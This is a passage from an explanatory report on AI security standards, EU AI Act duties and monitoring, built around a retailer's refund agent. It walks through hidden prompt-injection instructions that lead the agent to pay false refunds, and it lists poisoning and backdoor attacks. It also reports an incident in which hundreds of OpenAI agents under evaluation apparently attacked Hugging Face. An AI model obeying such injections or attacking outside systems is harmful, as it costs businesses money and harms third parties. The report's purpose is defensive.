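| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published in October 2026 | Advice on detection for each threat | No separate clause | Advice on mitigation for each threat |

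**NIST IR 8596**, a draft profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile considers these outcomes in three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI in an organisation's own security work, and Thwart covers protecting against attackers who use AI.

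The refund agent belongs under Secure. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives customer-service AI as one of the draft's examples. Using AI to sort the retailer's security alerts would come under Defend, and training staff to recognise AI-written emails from a fake manager would come under Thwart. A supplier could therefore claim to support the profile with a product that uses AI to find malware but does not protect AI agents.

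NIST took comments on the draft Cyber AI Profile until 30 January 2026 and held a workshop that month. According to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, the discussion was meant to shape the next draft. No later draft seems to have appeared, so "compliance" with the profile has no settled meaning yet. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) notes that NIST intends organisations to use the profile together with the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework.

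**The SP 800-53 overlays** would be more specific. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a baseline, or starting selection of those controls, to a type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. The planned use cases are generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and the work of AI developers.

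NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) sets out five volumes, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A to 8605D, with agents scheduled last, in the final volume. NIST intended to issue the first two for comment by the third quarter of US fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only the concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, so the schedule has probably slipped. NIST renamed the project that day to include the administration's term "super intelligence", and older documents still call it COSAiS.

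The retailer does not have to wait for the overlay, because SP 800-53 already contains controls for logging events, monitoring systems, handling incidents and limiting access. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, covers both users and processes that act on their behalf, so it fits an agent rather well.

**ETSI EN 304 223** is the only one of the four that sets final baseline requirements for AI security. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of data and models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia had adopted it by the end of 2025, and the Estonian entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*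 (2025), links it to no EU directive or regulation. National adoption does not by itself oblige a retailer to follow the standard, but a contract can.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters for monitoring. The UK government's 2025 code of practice on AI security, the basis for the ETSI standard, requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies. A supplier could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity with the ETSI standard, so a buyer can ask for an assessment rather than a statement of support.

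**ISO/IEC 27090** gives guidance on attacks against AI systems. Work on it began in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT, it covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. The standard gives each about a page on its nature, consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect.

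The control titles in ISO/IEC 42001 do not mention attacks, so a company certified to it could use the newer document to decide which attacks to test. But ISO27001security criticises the newer document for concentrating on deliberate outside attackers and largely disregarding design flaws, accidents and insiders. That focus would exclude a refund agent that misreads delivery dates, and might exclude an employee who tampers with the agent's prompt.

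### One hidden instruction, two documents

Suppose the white text with the $400 request is in the body of the email about faulty headphones rather than in the PDF receipt. The retailer's team looks up this case in the OWASP list for language models and then in the ETSI standard.

The email is a case of LLM01, prompt injection, in the OWASP list. Like NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the model may do and what its output can reach, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The damage comes from the payment, so the team also reads LLM03, which covers excessive agency. OWASP traces excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and recommends reducing the number of tools and what each tool can do.

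For the payment tool, that advice favours taking the amount and the payment card from the retailer's own records, so that the model cannot set either. The drawback of removing this function is that staff would have to handle partial refunds.

The OWASP entries don't specify who maintains the tool, what the retailer records or when it tests again. The ETSI principles cover these points, and the actions in the second column are one way to apply them to this email.

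| ETSI principle | What the team could do |
|---|---|
| 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks | Record hidden instructions as a risk and estimate the loss before anyone would notice |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Name the manager who reviews refused refunds and may switch off payments |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Save the prompt and model version so that an investigator can rerun the email |
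| 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Send test emails with hidden instructions before release and count the payments |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Log each request and compare every refund with its order |
| 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Correct the weakness that let an attack through, then repeat the tests |

ETSI names indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, but its principles apply to every kind of AI system and do not supply test emails. A tester with only the standard might send 50 openly worded demands for money, see the agent refuse them all and mark Principle 9 as complete. The threat catalogues suggest further cases. The 2026 edition of LLM01, for instance, covers instructions in images and audio, and instructions that persist in memory. The retailer could put the line in a photograph of the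 headphones or in a delivery note, and check whether it still affects the customer's next case.

### Two meanings of continuous monitoring

A security team may say that it already has "continuous monitoring", and be right in its own sense of the term. In NIST's guidance for federal agencies, the phrase means staying aware of security, weaknesses and threats so that managers can make decisions about risk. Much of this work is checking whether controls are in place and effective. "Continuous" means often enough for those decisions, which may be daily for one control and yearly for another.

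SP 800-53 separates continuous monitoring (CA-7), which belongs to the family on assessment and authorisation, from system monitoring (SI-4), which covers detecting attacks and unauthorised connections. Confusingly, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework uses "continuous monitoring" for a category under its detect function, which covers watching networks, people and software for signs of trouble.

Neither activity necessarily covers what a model does with an email. Suppose the retailer's dashboard checks 40 settings every morning, including whether logging is on, the payment tool's key is less than 30 days old, the injection scan is running and former employees have no access. All 40 checks pass. During the day the agent obeys a newly worded instruction in an email and pays five false claims. The dashboard still shows no problem because none of its checks examines payments. Ordinary attack detection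 may also miss the false claims, because the agent uses its own valid key, at a normal hour, to call a tool it calls hundreds of times a day.

Conversely, the retailer might compare every refund with its order but leave a former employee's password active. That person could change the order records so that false refunds match them.

A planted test connects the two kinds of monitoring because it checks the state of a control by observing what the system does. Every hour, software sends a known hidden instruction from a test account through the live system and checks that the payment tool refuses it. If the control fails at 9:10, the 10:00 test will detect the failure, after the agent has handled about 330 more customer emails at its usual rate. The test account should have no real money behind it. Passing shows only that the control still stops that instruction, so the retailer also has to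 inspect real refunds.

### Ordinary security or controls for models

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. One view is that an AI agent is software like any other with access to data and money, and that familiar measures will protect it if applied properly. The control documents tend toward this view. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. NIST's concept paper for the overlays, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), calls the risks distinct from those of traditional software but bases its response on "familiar SP 800-53 controls".

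Kearns supports part of this view by arguing that an agent should count as a new user role, with the same access controls and logging as a human user. Some injections also begin as conventional attacks, such as tampering with a database record that the agent later reads. The policy file in Kearns's redesign blocks any tool not on its list, but it would not detect if a supplier's tool changed after approval. Kearns suggests locking or verifying the tool's definition, much as companies already check that a software update is the one they approved.

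The case for separate controls starts with the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in a language model. In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never executes the text. Language models have no equally reliable defence. Input checks are also much less effective for them, because a program can require an order number to have eight digits, but no comparable rule defines a valid complaint about headphones.

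Maintenance also differs. A programmer who fixes a faulty line of code can usually explain why the same attack will now fail. When a developer retrains a model to resist an injection, the evidence that the fix works is statistical, and a slightly reworded injection may still work. The retailer therefore has to repeat its attack tests and report a success rate, whereas a conventional scan may only need to confirm that the corrected version is installed.

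Access controls are also weak against harm within the permitted task, such as the altered diagnoses in Kearns's experiment. One instruction injected through a retrieved note announcing a "system update" still fooled two of the five models after the redesign. Kearns concludes that detection may be necessary wherever a tool returns text, not only where the request enters.

OWASP's advice falls between the two positions because it names risks particular to language models, but its main recommendation is the conventional one of limiting the damage a manipulated model can do. In September 2026, OWASP took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend OWASP's guidance to runtime enforcement.

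How much conventional controls can prevent depends on whether the organisation has an independent record to check the agent against. The retailer has one for refunds, because its database holds the price, the delivery date and the payment card. Ordinary access control and a well-built payment tool should therefore prevent most of the financial loss, and they should be funded first. The retailer has no such record of the right answer when a customer asks whether a damaged charger is safe to use. If a hidden instruction in a product review makes the agent say yes, the reply breaks no permission and moves no money, so the retailer would need to check the content of the answer.

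## Overlap with legal duties and developers' commitments

Security standards and threat catalogues bind the retailer only if it adopts them or a contract refers to them, whereas a law applies to any system within its scope. Most of the EU AI Act's rules on logs, monitoring and attacks concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and biometrics, and paying refunds is not among them. A retailer that sells in Europe has to tell customers they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act does not require it to keep the refund agent's logs or report the agent's mistakes.

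Suppose the retailer also rents a tool that ranks applications for its warehouse jobs in Europe. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. The software company that sells it is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer.

The Act's definition of a provider, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, is broader than the everyday one and covers anybody who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The retailer built the refund agent around a rented model, so it is probably the agent's provider as well as its deployer. This matters little for refunds, but if the retailer built its own ranking tool in the same way, it would take on the provider's duties, including security measures, a monitoring plan and incident reports.

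### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, so summaries that say they all apply from August 2026 are out of date. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text.

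| Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment (Articles 12, 15 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The start date is harder to determine for Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX, so artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to any systems yet.

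Older systems get a further exemption. If the provider lawfully sold the first copy of the ranking tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A retailer that rents the tool in 2029 may therefore get one that nobody has assessed under the Act. The retailer should ask for the date of the first sale and a list of design changes since then.

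### Logs and the deployer's monitoring

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs have to help identify risks and substantial changes, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Except for certain biometric systems, the article does not list what an entry must contain. One provider might record the application, the score and the model version, while another records only the score and the time. The second log would be little help in explaining why an applicant ranked last, so the retailer should specify the contents in its contract.

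Under Article 26, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions for using the tool, monitor its operation and assign competent people to oversee it. If the retailer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as one on data protection, provides otherwise.

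Six months may be too short for a useful baseline. If the retailer hires most of its warehouse staff every September and deletes the logs in March, it will have no earlier logs to compare with the following September's. It could keep a summary, such as the share of each region's applicants that the tool recommended.

None of this requires software to check each ranking before anyone acts on it. Article 14 comes closer by requiring a design that lets a person disregard the tool's output or stop the tool. The Act lets the provider and deployer decide whether they also need software that stops individual bad decisions.

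### The attacks that Article 15 names

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no minimum scores. Its text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack.

| Attack in Article 15 | Possible example with the ranking tool |
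|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds invented employees with excellent reviews to the training data |
| Model poisoning | A ready-made component used in training contains a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant words a CV to get an undeserved high score |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone uses repeated queries to recover another applicant's details |
| Exploitation of model flaws | An applicant finds that a certain file format always gets the top score |

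Prompt injection is not on the list, but it is probably covered. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and an applicant who hides a line of white text telling the tool to rank her first has made such an input. Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its output. However, a provider that tests only the attacks named in the table may overlook injection.

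*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research uses "robustness" whether or not an attacker is involved. In Article 15 of the Act, the term mainly covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while attacks fall under cybersecurity. A supplier's "robustness report" full of injection tests may therefore be evidence for the cybersecurity requirement without showing that the system meets the robustness requirement.

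According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. The retailer can cite these requirements to ask what attack success rate the provider means by "appropriate", how many attempts that rate is based on, and what access the attacker is assumed to have.

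A provider may also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The Omnibus now states this link in the AI Act itself. One of its recitals limits the link to requirements covered by the product's EU declaration of conformity. Accuracy and robustness are not included, so a secure tool that misreads half the foreign diplomas would still not meet Article 15.

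The closest match to runtime inspection in the amended Act is a ban that is not limited to high-risk systems. From 2 December 2026, providers may not market AI systems that foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material without reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals to the Omnibus list runtime prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection as examples. According to the recitals, the safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification. This description of the attacker is vaguer than a limit of 100 attempts, but more specific than anything in Article 15.

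### Post-market monitoring

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out "post-market monitoring". They must collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. A provider might comply by analysing its customers' data every quarter, without observing any live requests.

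Runtime inspection can supply some of that data. For example, if the ranking tool withholds any ranking that omits an applicant's work history, the provider's analysis should include how many rankings were withheld each month, why, and what staff did about them.

The filter cannot replace the plan, partly because some defects become visible only across many customers. If the tool wrongly rejects one applicant with a foreign diploma per employer per month, no single employer is likely to notice, but a provider that collects such cases from 300 employers will have 300 each month. Many of these errors also produce no alert, since a complete and correctly formatted ranking can still be wrong, so the provider would have to ask employers to review a sample of rejected applications.

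The plan does not replace the filter either. A quarterly analysis may lead to a better tool in April, but a good applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected in January has probably found another job by then. When a supplier offers "AI Act monitoring", the retailer should therefore ask whether the service includes checks on individual rankings, analysis for the provider's plan, or both.

The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan. Under the Omnibus, it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to the recitals, this lets providers fit the plan to their own organisation. But the deadline is only three months before the first high-risk duties apply, so a provider that waits for the template could collect at most one quarter of data before then. It would do better to start with its own plan.

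### Reporting serious incidents

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A monitoring alert alone does not meet this definition. An injection that a filter blocks does not count because it has harmed nobody, although it would interest a security team. A wrong ranking that breaches discrimination law may count even if every monitor showed normal values.

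The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that supervises products) in the country where it occurred. If the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the reporting scheme that sets the deadlines for general-purpose models.

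| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

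These are maximum time limits. For most incidents, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first.

Suppose the retailer discovers on 1 March 2028 that the tool has rejected every applicant over 50. Article 26 requires the retailer to inform the provider immediately. Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, but the text does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts. If the retailer's awareness counts here, the provider must report by 16 March, and a retailer that waits ten days to tell the provider leaves it only five days to report.

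The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with an engineer's wish to fix the fault at once. Before retraining the system or editing its prompt, the provider should save the old version, the settings and the logs. Suspending the system would normally stop the harm without destroying evidence.

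DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the law's definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template, and opened them to consultation until 7 November 2025. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Monitoring could detect all four, but someone would still have to judge whether the harm was serious. The final guidance does not seem to have appeared, although the Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025.

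Technical standards are late as well. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the EU has recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide this presumption. The Omnibus cites the delay in preparing harmonised standards as one reason for postponing the duties, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also mentions their absence. Until these standards exist, the provider of the ranking tool has to justify its own choice of tests, and the retailer has no official benchmark to compare them with.

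### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model can have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The supplier must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

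The retailer could easily misread both security duties. The adversarial testing has to identify systemic risks, so a supplier could test thoroughly for whether the model helps with biological weapons and never test whether it grants improper refunds. Cybersecurity in this article means protecting the model itself, for example against theft of its weights. A model that is well protected against theft can still follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

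Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table's last column come from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to act legal, suppliers also update the report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models formally began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The retailer will probably not receive these reports, since suppliers send them to the authorities. It could ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to notify it of incidents affecting the retailer's system.

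### Model risk in American banks

US bank regulators were asking banks to keep monitoring their models long before the AI Act. Their best-known text, SR 11-7 (2011), advised banks to review each model at least once a year. Many articles still cite it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other federal bank regulators issued the same text.

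The new guidance describes ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. An effective plan may also include procedures for responding to problems. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the model and its materiality, which combines how much business the model affects with what it is used for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to identify the model and watch its performance and any conditions that could make it material.

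Suppose a bank runs a store card for the retailer, and its credit model predicts that 300 of 10,000 new cardholders will miss payments in the first year. If 450 do, the bank would compare the difference with its own threshold and perhaps recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance calls this outcomes analysis. Here it has to wait a year for actual results, so the bank would also want to watch for earlier signs, such as a change in applicants' incomes.

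The recommendation to monitor is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve says that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism, though a bank may face action if poor model risk management leads to unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. If the bank used an agent to refund card fees, SR 26-2 would apply to the credit model but not to the agent. It also wouldn't cover a fixed $100 limit in the payment tool, because its definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The bank's general risk management is supposed to deal with such cases. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports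 that the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

A supplier that offers a bank "SR 11-7 compliance" for an AI agent is therefore citing a withdrawn document whose replacement does not cover agents. The ideas may still be useful, especially comparing predictions with outcomes. The Federal Reserve also recommends "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. The retailer could apply this to its refund agent by having someone outside the team that built it choose the cases for review.

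### What developers promise about their models

Developers of the most capable models have also published frameworks, which address much larger harms than the retailer's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development.

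In this framework, monitoring and testing provide evidence that a safeguard works. If a model could help someone build a weapon, OpenAI might train it to refuse dangerous requests, scan conversations for them, and have experts try to get past both safeguards. OpenAI can then measure how often the experts succeed and how much effort they need. Monitoring after release adds evidence about attacks that real users find.

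The framework has already affected what customers can buy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the publicly released version refuses advanced cyber requests. It may refuse some requests from a retailer that wants it to write attack tests for the retailer's own refund agent.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a similar purpose but now works differently. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the risks of the company's models and the measures against them. It also removed a promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it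 lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Supporters of such flexibility can argue that a company learns little by following rules that no longer fit its models, and that a pause by one developer may let a less careful one take the lead. For a deployer, though, the change shows that a safeguard in this year's framework may be gone next year. California's Senate Bill 53 limits this freedom somewhat. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework and to explain material changes within 30 days. Developers can still make such changes, and the state's attorney general, rather than the developers' customers, enforces the law.

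The retailer can reasonably treat a developer's published tests as evidence about the harms they cover. If a customer asks the refund agent for help with a chemical weapon, the provider's classifiers will probably handle the request better than anything the retailer could build. But the retailer cannot infer from those tests that the model will keep to the 30-day rule, because they do not cover refunds or the retailer's own prompt, data and tools.

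Provider monitoring can cause the retailer a problem if all the agent's requests go through one account, because a customer who repeatedly asks for dangerous material could get the whole account suspended. If the provider accepts pseudonymous customer identifiers, the retailer can attach them to requests so that the provider can block only that customer. The retailer should also know how it will handle refunds if the model becomes unavailable overnight.

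### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was attacked while OpenAI was evaluating agents' cybersecurity skills. The incident tested how quickly OpenAI could recognise harm from its own agents. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and accounts by Fortune and Axios give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
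|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack took place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports |

OpenAI identified the likely source a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The records must have been detailed enough to support that count afterwards, but they did not lead OpenAI to contain the agents during the attack.

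METR's review makes the account more credible than a report by OpenAI alone would be, although METR presumably depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. The public reports appeared 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents. If the legal five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied, and the period began on 20 July, the first report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 July. Such reports are not normally public, so the dates in the table do not show whether OpenAI had to file one or did.

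The agents were running in an evaluation rather than a customer's product, so a retailer that monitored only its live systems would have missed a comparable event. The retailer's test environment needs the same logs and limits as the live one, particularly if it contains working credentials. Someone outside the company may also notice a problem first. The retailer can rehearse this by giving its staff only a time and the address of an outside server whose owner has supposedly complained, then measuring how long they take to find and switch off the agent that contacted it.

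## Building one register of controls and evidence

The log of a refund could serve a certification auditor, a security team working from the ETSI standard and a manager following NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If each keeps a separate list of controls, the retailer will describe the same log three times, and the descriptions will soon become inconsistent. A register avoids this by putting all the controls the retailer operates in a single list, with the evidence for each and the outside requirements it helps to meet. The links to those requirements need the most care, because a careless link can lead readers to assume that meeting one requirement also meets another.

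### Four relations between requirements

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for making one in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*. They object that many crosswalks link two requirements without showing whether the two are equivalent, overlap, or depend on each other. Four relations cover most of what the retailer needs to record.

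**Same control** means that one control, operated once, meets both requirements. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 and SP 800-53 both have a control on logging events, and one log can meet both. If the match is partial, the register should note what remains. Injection tests, for instance, meet only part of MEASURE 2.7, which also covers resilience.

**Same evidence for different controls** means that one record documents two separate activities. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), a merged set of controls for AI in transport, gives the example of training data. Checking that the data are complete and examining them for unfair bias are different tasks, but one data quality report can cover both. Sharing the report saves paperwork, though somebody still has to do both tasks.

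**The same term can have different meanings.** For example, SP 800-53 and AI suppliers often use "continuous monitoring" for different activities. A keyword search would match the two, but neither activity replaces the other.

**No counterpart** means that one document contains a requirement that the other lacks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) points out that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue prescribes no controls or governance practices. ATLAS lists mitigations, but a retailer that works only from ATLAS has no requirement to give anyone the power to stop the agent.

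The three tests that Butt and colleagues apply to each pair of requirements also help to choose among these relations. The first is whether both requirements call for the same action on the same object. If so, they describe the same control, even if two assessors want different documents. The second is whether one document would satisfy an assessor for either requirement. A pair that fails the first test but passes the second shares only evidence. The third is whether every way of meeting one requirement also meets the other. If so, the retailer can write its control to the stricter requirement. If neither is stricter overall, the control has to satisfy both in full.

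Two requirements can also conflict, which Scarfone and colleagues call a "contrary" relation. For example, a contract might require the retailer to keep customers' emails for two years when its privacy policy says they will be deleted after six months. Rewording the register can't resolve this conflict, so the retailer has to change one of the two documents.

### Filling in the register

The retailer starts with the system rather than the frameworks. The first entry names the refund agent's owner and lists the agent's model, prompt version, tools, data sources, users and legal status. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) recommends recording a system's legal classification separately from its measured risk, so that a reassuring measurement never overrides a legal duty. Separate records also keep a light legal classification from hiding a serious risk. The refund agent is not high-risk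 under the EU AI Act, but it can still lose a lot of money. The tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so it needs its own entry.

Next, the retailer lists the controls it already has and fills in one row for each. If it started from the frameworks instead, it would have 72 rows for the AI Risk Management Framework alone, and many of them would be about the same log.

| Control | Risk | Test | Threshold | Evidence | Responsible |
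|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging | Nobody can reconstruct a wrong refund | Trace ten refunds a month from the payment provider's list back to the email | All ten traced within an hour | Trace results with case numbers | Head of customer systems |
| Inspection of tool calls | The agent pays a forbidden amount | Request $400 on an $89 test order every hour | No forbidden payment | Refusals with reasons, and test results | Payments engineer |
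| Drift alarm | The mix of emails changes unnoticed | Replay an old week with extra refund requests | Alarm if any topic's share moves by more than five percentage points | Alarms, with the response to each | Data analyst |
| Injection testing | A hidden instruction triggers a payment | Send 300 hidden instructions, as a customer who has not seen the prompt, after every change | No forbidden payment | Test emails, results, and model and prompt versions | Security lead |
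| Manual stop | A faulty agent keeps paying | Hold an unannounced drill every quarter, sometimes at night | Payments stop within 15 minutes | Drill record with times | Duty manager |

The retailer chooses the thresholds itself and should be able to explain them. The agent issues 20 refunds an hour of at most $100 each, so if stopping it takes 15 minutes, it can issue about five more refunds, worth at most $500. The loss would be larger if a fault made the agent issue refunds faster. 300 injection tests without a success rule out only success rates above about 1% per attempt, so the retailer still needs the limit in the payment tool.

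The retailer then attaches the outside requirements and marks how each relates to the control. The following table gives two for each control.

| Control | Requirement | Relation | Limit of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logging | ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 | Same control | The auditor may also ask who reads the log |
| Event logging | ETSI EN 304 223, Principle 12 | Same control, in part | The principle also covers monitoring behaviour |
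| Inspection of tool calls | AI RMF, MEASURE 2.4 | Same evidence | The refusals document monitoring, but the outcome does not require blocking |
| Inspection of tool calls | OWASP LLM03 (2026 list) | Same control, in part | OWASP also recommends removing unneeded tools |
| Drift alarm | AI RMF, MEASURE 2.4 | Same control, in part | The alarm covers the mix of emails, not the quality of replies |
| Drift alarm | SP 800-53, CA-7 | Same word, different meaning | CA-7 concerns the state of security controls |
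| Injection testing | ETSI EN 304 223, Principle 9 | Same control, in part | The principle covers other kinds of testing too |
| Injection testing | ISO/IEC 42001 | No counterpart by title | Somebody should check the full text |
| Manual stop | AI RMF, MANAGE 2.4 | Same control | A drill has to show that the stop works |
| Manual stop | MITRE ATLAS | No counterpart | ATLAS catalogues attacks |

Scarfone and colleagues advise mapping a sample first and having other experts review it to reduce individual bias. They also advise recording the reason for each link. Without the reasons in the last column, a new employee would have to repeat the whole comparison to find out why the drift alarm does not satisfy CA-7.

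### One log for several readers

A complete log entry for a refund holds the case number, the email and its attachments, the model and prompt versions, each tool call, the payment tool's decision and any staff action. An ISO auditor can use it to confirm that the retailer records events. An analyst can count wrong refunds for MEASURE 2.4, and a security team can look for other emails with the same hidden line. The retailer needs to collect the entry only once, but these readers need different parts of the log.

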